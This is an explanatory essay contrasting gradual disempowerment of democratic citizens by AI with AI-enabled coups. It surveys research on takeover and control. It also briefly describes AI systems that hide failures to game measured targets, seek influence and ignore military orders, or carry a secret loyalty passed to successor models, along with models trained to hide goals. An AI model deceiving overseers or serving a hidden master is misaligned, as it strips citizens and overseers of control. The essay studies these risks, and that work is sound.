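# How democratic publics could lose power to AI: gradual disempowerment compared with a coup

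## What it would mean for citizens to lose power without a coup

A democratic public is the citizens of a democracy acting together, as voters, taxpayers, workers, jurors, soldiers and protesters. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) describe two ways a public could lose control of its government. A small group could use AI to seize the state. Alternatively, elections, courts and rights could stay in place while governments and firms come to need citizens less, until what citizens want has little effect on what happens. Two invented scenarios, set in the same country of ten million people, show the difference.

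In the first scenario, a president loses an election in November and the chief of the army tells her to go. In an earlier decade she would have had to leave, because she could not have held a building without soldiers. But the police now run several thousand armed drones and patrol vehicles, all commanded from one office in the presidential palace. On a Tuesday night the machines surround parliament, the supreme court and the state broadcaster. By Wednesday she rules by decree, and everybody in the country can name the date democracy ended.

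In the second, the president loses the election and hands over power. Her successor has promised cheap housing in the north, but for six years the housing ministry has used an AI system to choose sites and draft the budget, and the system recommends the south. Officials may overrule it, but the last one who did so ran badly over budget, and nobody left in the ministry understands the models well enough to defend a different plan. The new minister therefore approves the system's plan. Much the same happens in health, schools and policing. Four years later, annoyed voters elect the other party, and its ministers also approve what the systems recommend.

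The second story resembles ordinary bureaucracy in that ministers already rely on civil servants and on treasury models they do not understand. It differs partly because civil servants are citizens: they vote, they can leak, and a minister can question them until they explain their reasoning. The order of events in the housing ministry follows *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In that guide, the leaders who adopt AI first benefit from it, their rivals copy them, and officials discover only later that they understand the systems running key services too poorly to change them.

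### The terms

The first scenario is a coup, an illegal seizure of state power by a small group using force or the threat of it. When AI systems do work that once required many human supporters, such as soldiers, it is an AI-enabled coup. The drones play that role here, and Tom Davidson and colleagues have analysed the danger at length. In an executive takeover, an elected leader already in office removes the checks on their own power, often by legal steps. For example, a governing majority may break no law when it lowers the retirement age for judges and fills the empty seats with loyalists. Intention distinguishes executive takeovers from what happens in the housing ministry better than speed does, because executive takeovers can also take years. Somebody deliberately pursues a coup or an executive takeover, but in the second scenario citizens can lose power even if everyone involved only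 wants a sensible housing budget.

The ministry uses automated decision-making, in which software decides matters that officials or managers used to decide. Sometimes the software decides outright, as when a bank's program refuses a loan. In other cases a person signs the decision but has neither the time nor the knowledge to do anything else, so the software settles it in practice.

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without anyone needing to plan it. The name comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). In the mild form, relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. A retired couple's income might rise every year, for example, while no office-holder has any reason to answer their letters. In the severe form, absolute disempowerment,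 people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. The same couple could not pay for heating, and complaining to anyone would not help.

People influence institutions through explicit and implicit control. Explicit control is what they exert on purpose, by voting, suing, striking or boycotting, as when a parent votes against the mayor for closing a school. Implicit control is the influence they have because institutions cannot run without their work, taxes and cooperation. A city needs its bus drivers to turn up, so the transport office considers what they will put up with before any of them complains. The two kinds of control depend on each other. A strike is explicit control, but it works because the city needs the drivers. If the city switched to driverless buses, the drivers could still legally strike, but it would have no effect.

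In the second scenario every instrument of explicit control survives, so it is hard to say when citizens have lost power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines people as permanently disempowered when they lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it, which could happen amid prosperity. Delegation alone does not meet this definition, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. By that test, a parliament that could cancel the housing contract next spring and hire planners still holds the power it has delegated. But nobody can be sure the option is real until somebody tries to use it, and the longer the ministry goes without planners, the less likely anyone is to try.

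People also disagree about whether the loss would be bad. 80,000 Hours allows that some versions might look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society managed by benevolent AI systems. It lists this among the reasons the problem might be less pressing, along with the hope that advanced AI will help people avoid it, and says it is very uncertain how likely any of the scenarios is. Almost nobody defends a coup in this way. For a democrat, though, even the utopian version involves a loss, because citizens who cannot make the AI systems obey them no longer rule, however well they are treated.

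### The idea before 2025

The worry that AI might end human control slowly is at least two decades old. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) discussed existential risks, outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He separated "bangs", sudden disasters that cause extinction, from "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation drifts gradually and irrevocably away from nearly everything people value.

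Bostrom's main whimper scenario is evolutionary. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so competition among them would be far faster than among humans. Minds that spent some of their resources on unproductive things they cared about, which he calls "hobbyists", would be outcompeted by minds that did not. Under nearly perfect property rights, the hobbyists would keep what they owned, but their share of the total would shrink. Without such rights, they would probably die out. These two outcomes closely resemble relative and absolute disempowerment. Bostrom thought that taxing the other minds to support the hobbyists could remedy this, but that societies without such a tax would outcompete those with one.

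Bostrom added the idea that a slow loss could be as final as a sudden one. The same paper also describes an early version of the coup route, a repressive world government run by a small group that controls the first superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. But the slow loss, which he calls a "whimper", takes place in a remote, "posthuman" future and doesn't involve voters.

*What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019), describes how people could lose power gradually, starting from the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Reported crime, for example, is easier to measure than actual safety. Machine learning widens this gap because it tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well. In his scenario, police forces that use it first reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of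 security by honest means, but eventually do so by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Legislation similarly drifts towards only seeming to solve problems. People notice and patch the measures for a while, until the patching becomes too complicated for unaided human reasoning and they hand that over to machines too.

Christiano added that there might be no single point at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a time, and the forces taking control from them would resemble corporate lobbying or the everyday problem of agents failing to serve the people they act for. Some states might sharply slow their use of AI, but they would then fall behind economically and militarily. In the second, more violent half of the post, AI systems that seek influence for themselves cause a collapse. He thought this could also happen quietly, with military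 leaders giving an order one day and finding it ignored.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that such half-way states are unstable. He argued that if people have fairly well aligned AI systems, which do roughly what people intend, they will use them to build better ones and reverse the damage. If they can no longer reverse it, they will go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano had conceded in the same exchange that the slow period could seem "pretty brief" to an onlooker, perhaps a year or so before machines took over by force. This makes it hard to keep the two routes apart, because if the slow route lasted only months, a public that lost its influence quietly would soon face robot armies anyway, much as it would in a seizure. The objection is weaker if AI systems stay obedient, because the officials and owners who instruct them would then have no takeover to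 fear, and the half-way state could last.

In *TASRA*, the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) classify large-scale harms from AI by who would be accountable, and list first the harms for which nobody in particular is. They illustrate these harms with a story about a "production web". Companies buy software that recommends profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do most of their own jobs. Highly automated firms close deals faster, so they prefer to deal with one another, and firms that insist on human staff cannot match their prices. Eventually, a group of companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need.

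Nobody in the story suffers at first. Goods get cheaper, and most of the people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Auditors find few records that a human could read, and board members cannot tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies' aims are harmful, they depend on those companies for basic needs, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen are running low. The story's best ending is an orderly shutdown followed by decades of economic dislocation.

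Critch and Russell present the story as fiction. It added to the debate by explaining how each step could happen without a villain or a rebellious machine, because every firm automates to keep up with its competitors. Their real precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The crash is fair evidence that systems no one jointly designed can cause harm, but weak evidence that the harm would be irreversible, which matters most here, because people stepped in afterwards and repaired the damage. The story also gives government little role beyond that of a confused auditor. A state with working police and the ability to cut the power should be able to do more than that, unless something had already weakened it.

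The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh then named the fast and slow versions decisive and accumulative risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). A decisive risk runs through an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She connected two literatures whose authors had mostly ignored each other. Misinformation, surveillance, discrimination and job losses are usually treated as ethical or social problems separate from existential risk, but on the accumulative view they can be its early stages.

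Kasirzadeh's decisive and accumulative paths don't quite match a coup and gradual disempowerment. Her decisive cases mostly involve machines escaping human control, whereas in an AI-enabled coup the machines do what somebody tells them. Her accumulative path needs a trigger and a collapse, but the country with the housing ministry might never collapse and could go on holding well-run elections for a century.

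### AI agents and public attention in late 2026

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. In *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* (CBS News, October 2026), the reporter Shaun Raviv writes that big technology companies seem to release a new assistant almost daily, among them Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's dots. In firms, programmers routinely have AI write their code, and the taxi company Waymo had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Government use is older. Agencies in several democracies have for years let much simpler software score benefit claims or pick tax returns for audit. The number of agents in use is a poor guide to how much authority has passed to software, because an agency can put an agent on every desk and still have its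 officials decide, or hand its most important decision to a single program.

Skorburg's essay *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026) contrasts Waymo's cars with general-purpose AI agents. Waymo's cars had to be reliable before the company could open the service to the public, and the essay reports that they have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Companies have released general-purpose agents while their reliability is still far behind their capability. Skorburg thinks this gap protects people from a sudden AI takeover for now. It presumably hampers a would-be dictator too, who could not rely on drones that misread one order in fifty. But most ways of closing the gap involve rebuilding human work around what the AI can do, much as Waymo began on the sunny, grid-planned streets of suburban Phoenix, and this rebuilding worries Skorburg more than an AI rebellion does. If Skorburg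 is right, making agents dependable enough for a ministry would also make the ministry hard to run without them.

By then the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News, which reported that researchers wanted preparation to start now and quoted one who called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". A day later, the technology site Futurism covered the story in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026). The article repeated the view of Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve evaluates the role of robots in workplaces. Chooi put gradual disempowerment at "the very top" of his list of worries, and added that many people feel powerless because a solution would take effort from the whole of society.

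Much of Landymore's evidence concerns private life, such as students who let a chatbot do their thinking and a hiking party that followed an AI's route and got stranded on a dangerous mountain. Those are failures of personal judgement, which a person can stop making at any time. The housing minister's position is worse because even if she completely distrusted the system and campaigned against it, no one in her department could draw up another plan.

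## The argument that governments stop serving people they no longer need

The housing minister in the earlier example lost control because nobody in her department understood its software any more. A determined government could regain control by hiring planners, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why it might not try. They argue that democratic states treat citizens fairly well mainly because they need citizens' taxes, work and cooperation, and that AI could supply substitutes for all three. A government with these substitutes could still serve its citizens but would have much less reason to.

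### The six claims

The argument consists of five premises and a conclusion:

1. Large systems such as governments and markets shape people's future, and at present they mostly deliver what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line through explicit and implicit control.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
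4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
6. Therefore, if the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

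The third claim covers only what would happen if the systems relied less on people, so the argument also needs a forecast that they will. Kulveit and colleagues base theirs mostly on competition, which pushes firms to automate much as it does in Critch and Russell's "production web". Governments fear falling behind rival states, and they like AI administrators that don't take bribes or build their own power base. Once people believe that machines will take over a kind of work, firms also stop training staff for it and students stop learning it, which makes automation of that work more likely.

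The third claim also combines two ideas that need separate support. If a state no longer needs nurses' taxes and labour, nurses have lost implicit control over it almost by definition. Most of the disagreement is about whether their votes also become less effective, which is a question of fact.

### Taxes, police and courts

Most governments depend largely on taxing what their citizens earn, so they gain when citizens earn more. If a state pays for a nurse's training, it collects tax on her higher wages for forty years. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that needing people's resources pushed states towards more responsive institutions. They add that even autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan had to educate their people, and that this helped lead to democracy about two generations later. If AI systems came to produce most of the economy's output, the state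 would get its revenue from the firms that run them. It might still train nurses out of kindness, but the training would no longer pay for itself. Governments funded by oil are already in a similar position.

Human police and soldiers restrain a government because they can refuse its orders. A government that badly hurts the families it recruits from risks a mutiny, or a revolt that its forces won't stop. Armed machines have no family ties to protesters, and AI surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it gathers. An elected government might buy patrol drones only to save money on police and never use them against anyone, but later protesters would still have less leverage because the government would rely less on human officers.

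People use discretion when they write, interpret and enforce laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take on much of this work, and they worry that law could become too complex for citizens to deal with unaided. This worry supports the argument about need less convincingly than the points about taxes and police do. Citizens already rely on lawyers, and a tenant with a cheap AI adviser might understand her lease better than she does today. The more serious loss would be officials and judges who refuse to apply a bad rule, because software, although it can't be bribed, would apply the rule every time.

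Kulveit and colleagues accept that such a state could look better than the present one, with less crime, less petty corruption, more revenue and better services. Citizens would still vote, but the government could more easily ignore the result or roll back a civil liberty, because it would no longer depend on the people who objected.

### How the losses add up, and why redistribution may not help

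Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, culture and the state, which people usually expect to keep each of them in check, can do as much harm as good. States regulate markets and public opinion shapes what states do, but the tobacco industry also spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

A company that replaces its staff with AI saves on wages. It can spend some of the savings on lobbying against limits on automation and on persuading the public that automation is normal and good. Friendlier laws and public opinion could then let it automate more. Meanwhile, the people it dismissed have less money to give to a campaign or a union.

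Culture could change in ways that make resistance harder. AI systems would write much of what people read and watch, and some people would have AI friends or partners whose interests they wanted to defend. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that destructive ideologies have so far needed living followers, so a movement that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. That limit would disappear if machines could keep such a movement going.

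Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income is the obvious remedy for lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues say that this moves the burden from the economy to the state, which faces the same pressures. Suppose a couple earn 60,000 a year and pay 15,000 of it in tax, which the treasury would lose if they emigrated. After automation they have no wages and the state pays them 40,000, which it would save if they emigrated. They may live about as well as before, but they can no longer pressure the state by threatening to leave, and it can now pressure them by threatening to stop the payments.

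This is a weak argument against redistribution, since the couple would have nothing without the payments. But it suggests that the payments would need protection other than the government's self-interest, such as a constitution enforced by courts or elections that ministers could lose.

Kulveit and colleagues find that other remedies also create new risks. If citizens give the state power to shield them from AI propaganda, it also gains power over what they hear. If they respond by making government more directly democratic, AI's influence on public opinion affects the state more.

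### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a related argument in which humans stay in power. They say that states, corporations and bureaucracies look after ordinary people because people provide taxes or profits, and because they can affect who holds power by voting or by threatening the regime. AI that can replace most labour would remove the financial reason. Without money, they argue, people would also find it harder to make political demands.

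The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people badly. There are exceptions, and Drago and Laine's cases include Norway and Oman, whose governments spent much of their oil money on the public. They expect the AI version to be stronger because AI doesn't run out, whereas rulers who know their oil will run out have a long-term reason to develop other industries. Oil also takes workers to extract, while AI with good enough robots could do the work of the drillers, the soldiers and the civil servants.

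Some people reply that certain jobs will always be safe because customers want a human to do them. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, for example. Drago and Laine accept this but say the problem is who would pay. A state that gained nothing from educated citizens would have no financial reason to fund schools, and parents without wages could not pay fees.

Drago and Laine give three explanations for why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries: the moral ideas of the Enlightenment, growing wealth, and the advantage a state gains from having free, prosperous and educated citizens. AI would greatly increase wealth and remove much of the advantage, and its effect on moral ideas is hard to predict. Drago and Laine think people underrate the advantage as an explanation. If the two are wrong, and wealth and moral conviction were the main causes, a rich automated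 state might treat its citizens better than any government in history. Much of the dispute is about how much each of the three contributed.

Drago and Laine also differ from Kulveit and colleagues about who loses power. In *The Intelligence Curse*, the owners of capital and the heads of governments probably stay in control, at least for a while, and everyone else becomes irrelevant to them. Kulveit and colleagues think that presidents and chief executives could end up with no real control either.

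### When rulers give way

The theory of democratisation developed by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson clarifies the bargaining behind these arguments. In their account, elites gave poor people the vote when the poor could credibly threaten a revolt and elites would have lost more by suppressing it than by giving way. Elites gave votes, and not only money, because a ruler could break a promise of higher spending once the unrest had passed, but would find it much harder to take away a parliament that the poor had helped to elect.

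An example with made-up numbers shows how automation could change the rulers' calculation. Workers go on strike for cheaper housing, which would cost the rulers 30. Refusing would cost them 60 in lost output and 10 in repression, or 70 in total, so they concede. Some years later, machines do most of the work and much of the policing. A strike now costs the rulers only 10 in lost output and 5 in repression, or 15 in total. Meeting the same demand would still cost 30, so they refuse, even though the workers have the same right to strike as before.

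The workers still have some leverage, but they can now win only what costs the rulers less than 15, down from 70. If AI made the country so rich that cheap housing cost the rulers only 12, the workers would get it, and their disempowerment would be relative rather than absolute.

The example leaves out elections. If the rulers also counted the risk of losing office as a loss of 20, their total loss from refusing would be 35, and they would concede after all. Much therefore depends on whether the risk of losing an election can make a government concede when strikes no longer hurt it.

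The example also treats all workers alike. Automation might make most strikes harmless but leave a few hundred power-station and data-centre technicians able to stop everything. Nothing would oblige those technicians to use that leverage for anyone else.

### How much a state can raise by taxing work

Economists can put rough numbers on the tax part of the argument. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the largest share of national output that a government could collect by taxing labour. That maximum depends on capital's share of income (α) and on how strongly people cut their working hours when tax takes more of their pay (ε). If ε is 0.5, a 10% fall in take-home pay makes people work about 5% less.

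Workers receive a share 1−α of output, so a tax at rate τ raises τ(1−α) of it. But a higher rate also shrinks the economy. Hours worked fall in proportion to (1−τ)^ε, and output falls in proportion to (1−τ)^(ε(1−α)), a smaller drop, because labour is only one of the things that production needs. The government's revenue therefore varies with τ(1−τ)^(ε(1−α)). This is largest when τ = 1/(1+ε(1−α)), and at that rate labour tax raises the following share of output:

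(1−α) / (1+ε(1−α))

With ε = 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Capital's share of income (α) | Tax rate that raises the most | Most that labour tax can raise, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 77% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 10% |

These are upper limits, and no democracy is likely to take 77% of everyone's wages. The derivation also assumes a standard production function, a fixed stock of capital and an unchanged consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood put total US tax revenue at about a quarter of national output. Under these assumptions, with ε = 0.5, no tax rate on labour could raise that much once capital's share of output passed about 71%. They put capital's present share at roughly a third.

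A fall in labour's share of the economy need not mean that labour taxes raise less money. Korinek and Lockwood note that AI advanced enough to cut the share so far would probably also make the economy much larger. If output grew tenfold while α rose from 0.4 to 0.9, the most that labour tax could raise would roughly double. The share matters more for the argument about dependence, though, because a government that gets a tenth of its income from workers can risk annoying them, however large that tenth is.

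The state could also stay solvent. Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying on consumption taxes as labour's share of income falls, and calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could raise all of today's US revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) use the same formula in *Position* and would add a tax on the use of AI models. If AI systems eventually absorbed a large share of output themselves, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems' capital directly, at around 4% a year in their simplest model.

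Their proposals would fund the government without making it depend on its citizens. Even a consumption tax would not keep the state dependent on ordinary people if most of them lived on state payments, because when they shopped, the government would only be taking back part of what it had given them. Its net income would come from whoever owned the machines.

### Whether people are becoming less needed

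The forecast behind the argument has little support in the historical record. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that workers have received around 60% of US output for over a century, a period that includes electrification and the computer. Long, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called the worry about the tax base "likely overstated" in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (May 2026). Long also urged policymakers not to change taxes on the assumption that labour income will fall. Korinek and Lockwood say that large-scale displacement is not certain, because people may still want some things made or done by humans. They study the case because it would require the biggest changes to the tax system.

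A change may show up in hiring before it shows up in the labour share. Drago and Laine predicted in 2025 that big office-based firms would first hire fewer beginners, because cutting recruitment is easier than sacking people, and would lay people off later, perhaps during a recession. They expected automation to then move up through middle and senior management. Irwin and colleagues cite early evidence that people starting out in jobs exposed to AI have fared worse than experienced workers, which fits the first step. This is a warning for graduates, but it is much weaker evidence that states need people less, because losing the tax on some junior analysts' salaries barely affects government revenue. Firms also cut entry-level hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

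Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine put oil's share of state revenue at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and they would say the curse had arrived if ordinary democracies began to depend on AI companies to that extent. This test is useful because it measures the state's dependence on workers more directly than unemployment does.

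Good pay and employment figures now may not be very reassuring, however. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a simplified version of a simulation by Korinek and another economist, Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for years as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. In such a world, pay and employment would look healthy until quite late, so the argument is hard to refute with today's data.

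Matthew Barnett, whose work Drago and Laine quote, guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below what a person needs to live on by 2045, and about a two in three chance by 2125. So even people who take this possibility seriously are far from sure it will happen soon. Governments still depend heavily on workers.

### Objections and replies

Pensioners vote, and politicians court them although few have jobs. This suggests that political influence doesn't depend on economic usefulness. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, similarly expresses doubt that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. It cites the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax but kept their votes, a group Mitt Romney spoke about as a candidate for US president in 2012.

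The commentary argues, however, that ordinary people already have little effective influence, and that what they have comes from the trouble they can cause by striking, rebelling or voting. Pensioners also have protections that an unneeded majority would lack. They are a minority, most have relatives who work, and workers defend pensions because they expect to draw one. A government that cheated pensioners would lose the trust of the workers who fund it. The treatment of pensioners is therefore good evidence that a democracy can look after people who currently contribute nothing, but much weaker evidence that it would do so if hardly anyone contributed.

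Tom Davidson, who has also written on AI-enabled coups, raises a different objection in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control without noticing. If their AI systems were loyal and truthful, the systems would warn them, and a group that small could probably agree on a way to stop it. He thinks everyone could lose power even if AI systems did what their owners wanted, but he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power in a few people or a catastrophe caused by disloyal AI.

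An AI adviser's warning helps only people who can act on it. For example, a tenant whose adviser correctly predicts her eviction still has to move out. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* responds to the suggestion that everyone could have a loyal AI by arguing that people are not the only agents in the world. As an illustration, it gives people 60% of all agency, and corporations and states 20% each. Corporations and states would also have AI systems, probably better ones, so a personal adviser might not increase anyone's share. The post accepts that it would still help at the margin.

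Davidson agrees with Kulveit's group that states could lose their incentive to serve citizens whose labour had no value, and that power could pass to a fairly small number of owners, executives and officials. He mainly denies that those people would then lose power too, but ordinary citizens would have lost control of the government either way.

Davidson also suggests leaving much of the problem until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it, and they will have powerful AI to help them respond. This is reasonable if people still have enough leverage when the evidence becomes clear. In the strike example, workers who organise while a strike costs 60 can demand lasting protections and get them. If they wait for proof, and it arrives when a strike costs 10, they won't be able to do much about the problem. But if a country acts early by restricting useful AI and the danger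 never comes, it will be poorer for nothing.

Citizens might keep their influence by owning capital. Davidson points out that if wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and that AI could invest on their behalf. He adds that only a small fraction of people own much capital now, so by default this would keep some humans in charge, but not the public. Wider ownership would do more to preserve the public's influence.

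In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge accepts that humanity could end up living well as a class of investors, and says this may be close to the best outcome from a purely human point of view. But Kulveit and colleagues summarise the essay as arguing that ownership isn't enough to keep power when technology changes fast. England's landed aristocrats, for example, began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

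Another reason for doubt is that people have to spend some of their returns on living, while a fund run by AI can reinvest everything. If a family's shares return 10% a year and the family spends most of that, so that its holding grows by 3% a year, the holding almost doubles over twenty years. A fund that also earns 10% but spends nothing grows to nearly seven times its original size. The family is richer than before, but its wealth relative to the fund's has fallen to little more than a quarter of what it was.

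The aristocrats' story is less bleak than Millidge implies. Many of them stayed rich for generations because courts and police kept protecting their property. Citizens who lived on dividends would also need the state to protect their property, even though it would no longer rely on their work.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the forecast, arguing that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even when technology changes quickly. Drago and Laine list some of the same obstacles, including regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers. But gradual disempowerment could still happen if it took fifty years, so slow adoption alone doesn't refute the argument.

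But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of directing and checking AI systems. If they are right, governments would still need people, and a strike by these workers could stop the economy. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect AI to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee it closely.

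## The argument that AI makes coups easier, and how the two routes differ

If governments continue to need people to direct and check their AI systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, those people will be able to refuse orders as well as strike. Refusal has always been a problem for anyone trying to seize a state. The president in the opening scenario avoided this problem because her drones and patrol vehicles had no crews. The argument that AI makes coups easier is largely about how a leader could stop depending on people who might refuse.

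### Why coups have needed helpers

A few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country. The plotters needed their own soldiers to obey and the rest of the army, which could have crushed them, to stand aside.

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain why armies so often stand aside, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person wants to do whatever they expect the others to do. Officers don't want a civil war inside their own army, and they especially don't want to be on the losing side of one, so they join whoever they think will win. Singh rejects the idea that a coup is a small battle won by the stronger side, and the idea that it is a sort of election in which officers back the side they agree with. According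 to Orbach's (2017) review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their politics had little to do with their choice.

A made-up example shows how an officer's politics could matter so little. A colonel prefers the elected government. Backing the winner is worth 10 to him if the government wins and 4 if the plotters win. Backing the loser is worth −50 either way, because he would go to prison or worse. If he thinks the plotters will win with probability p, joining them is worth 4p − 50(1−p) to him, and staying loyal is worth 10(1−p) − 50p. Joining is better for him when p is above 60/114, or about 53%. For a second colonel who prefers the plotters, with the 10 and the 4 swapped, the threshold is about 47%. The two men disagree about who should rule, but if they judge the plotters' chances alike, they act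 differently only when they put those chances between 47% and 53%.

Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. In the *Breaking News Consumers Handbook* from the American radio programme On the Media, Singh said that their claims to be in control are usually premature and are meant to create self-fulfilling expectations. Defenders can do the same. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos went on television in his military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits the broadcast with defeating it. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but his supporters persuaded the country that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off their attack on the parliament.

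Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his dataset leaves out everything before 1950. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers had begun to lean towards the rebels when the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered it to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters broadcast from a major television station they had taken over, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh argues that the Turkish coup failed because the plotters left another channel running and had a newsreader read an anonymous statement, which convinced nobody.

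Singh also found that coups led by generals succeed more often, which he attributes to the generals' credibility. Sutton (2016), in a review of Singh's *Seizing Power*, points out that they may succeed more often simply because generals command more force.

These criticisms make it doubtful that expectations decide everything. The argument about AI requires only the more basic point that plotters depend on many people who could refuse, which the Turkish crowds also illustrate. But public dislike of military rule is not a dependable safeguard. The reviewer in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* once called a future coup in Lesotho unlikely because most citizens rejected military rule, but later admitted that such opinions are a poor guide to whether people will support an actual coup.

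### Three ways AI could replace the helpers

The fullest statement of the argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They say this is far beyond the AI that existed when they published in April 2025. They worry that such systems would have three features that human staff lack.

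The first is singular loyalty, which means that an AI workforce obeys one person or small group above the law. A leader has to earn a soldier's allegiance and can lose it, whereas the designers of a military robot decide whom it obeys. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect designers to choose blind obedience by default, because armies and governments will face pressure to buy systems that follow the law. But a head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to ask for obedience, and today's military AI already follows instructions while the human operator judges whether they are legal. In one of their scenarios, a government facing a hostile rival hurriedly buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.

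In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says he thinks a robot army that simply obeyed the president would clearly go against the intention of the US Constitution. But its drafters never considered robot armies, and he is not confident that the text forbids one.

In Singh's coordination game, the two colonels switch sides at 53% and 47%, but a machine built to obey the plotters would join them at any value of p and would not desert if the coup began to fail. With such machines, the Soviet plotters of 1991 would have had much less reason to call off their attack. Davidson thinks 10% of the forces could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing in a confused constitutional crisis.

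The second feature is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the ministry or army that bought it but works for somebody else. Davidson and his co-authors think an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely person to arrange this. If AI systems helped to build their successors, one compromised generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, and an army that tested only the finished product might check too late to find it. The plotter would then not need to persuade anyone, because the officers who bought and deployed the systems would be helping without knowing it.

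This depends heavily on AI that doesn't yet exist, at least in the form Forethought describes. Researchers have trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it, but Davidson and his co-authors call such deception basic and easy to discover. Building it into a model also takes a lot of technical work, which colleagues would notice, though Davidson and his co-authors expect that to change if AI takes over the work. Detection should improve as well, so the outcome may depend on whether auditors have AI as good as the audited company's.

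The third feature is exclusive access, meaning that a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. A plot needs lawyers, planners, engineers and hackers, any of whom might expose it, but AI could do their work. If everybody had the same AI, different groups could check one another's power. Davidson and his co-authors think access may narrow because rising costs will leave fewer leading AI projects, and because executives or officials may cite security as a reason to keep the most dangerous systems to themselves.

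Each feature makes the others easier to get. An executive with openly obedient AI researchers could have them build secretly loyal systems for the army. A president with an exceptionally good AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal drones past parliament. And secretly loyal systems could give everybody else bad advice.

### Paths to a seizure of power

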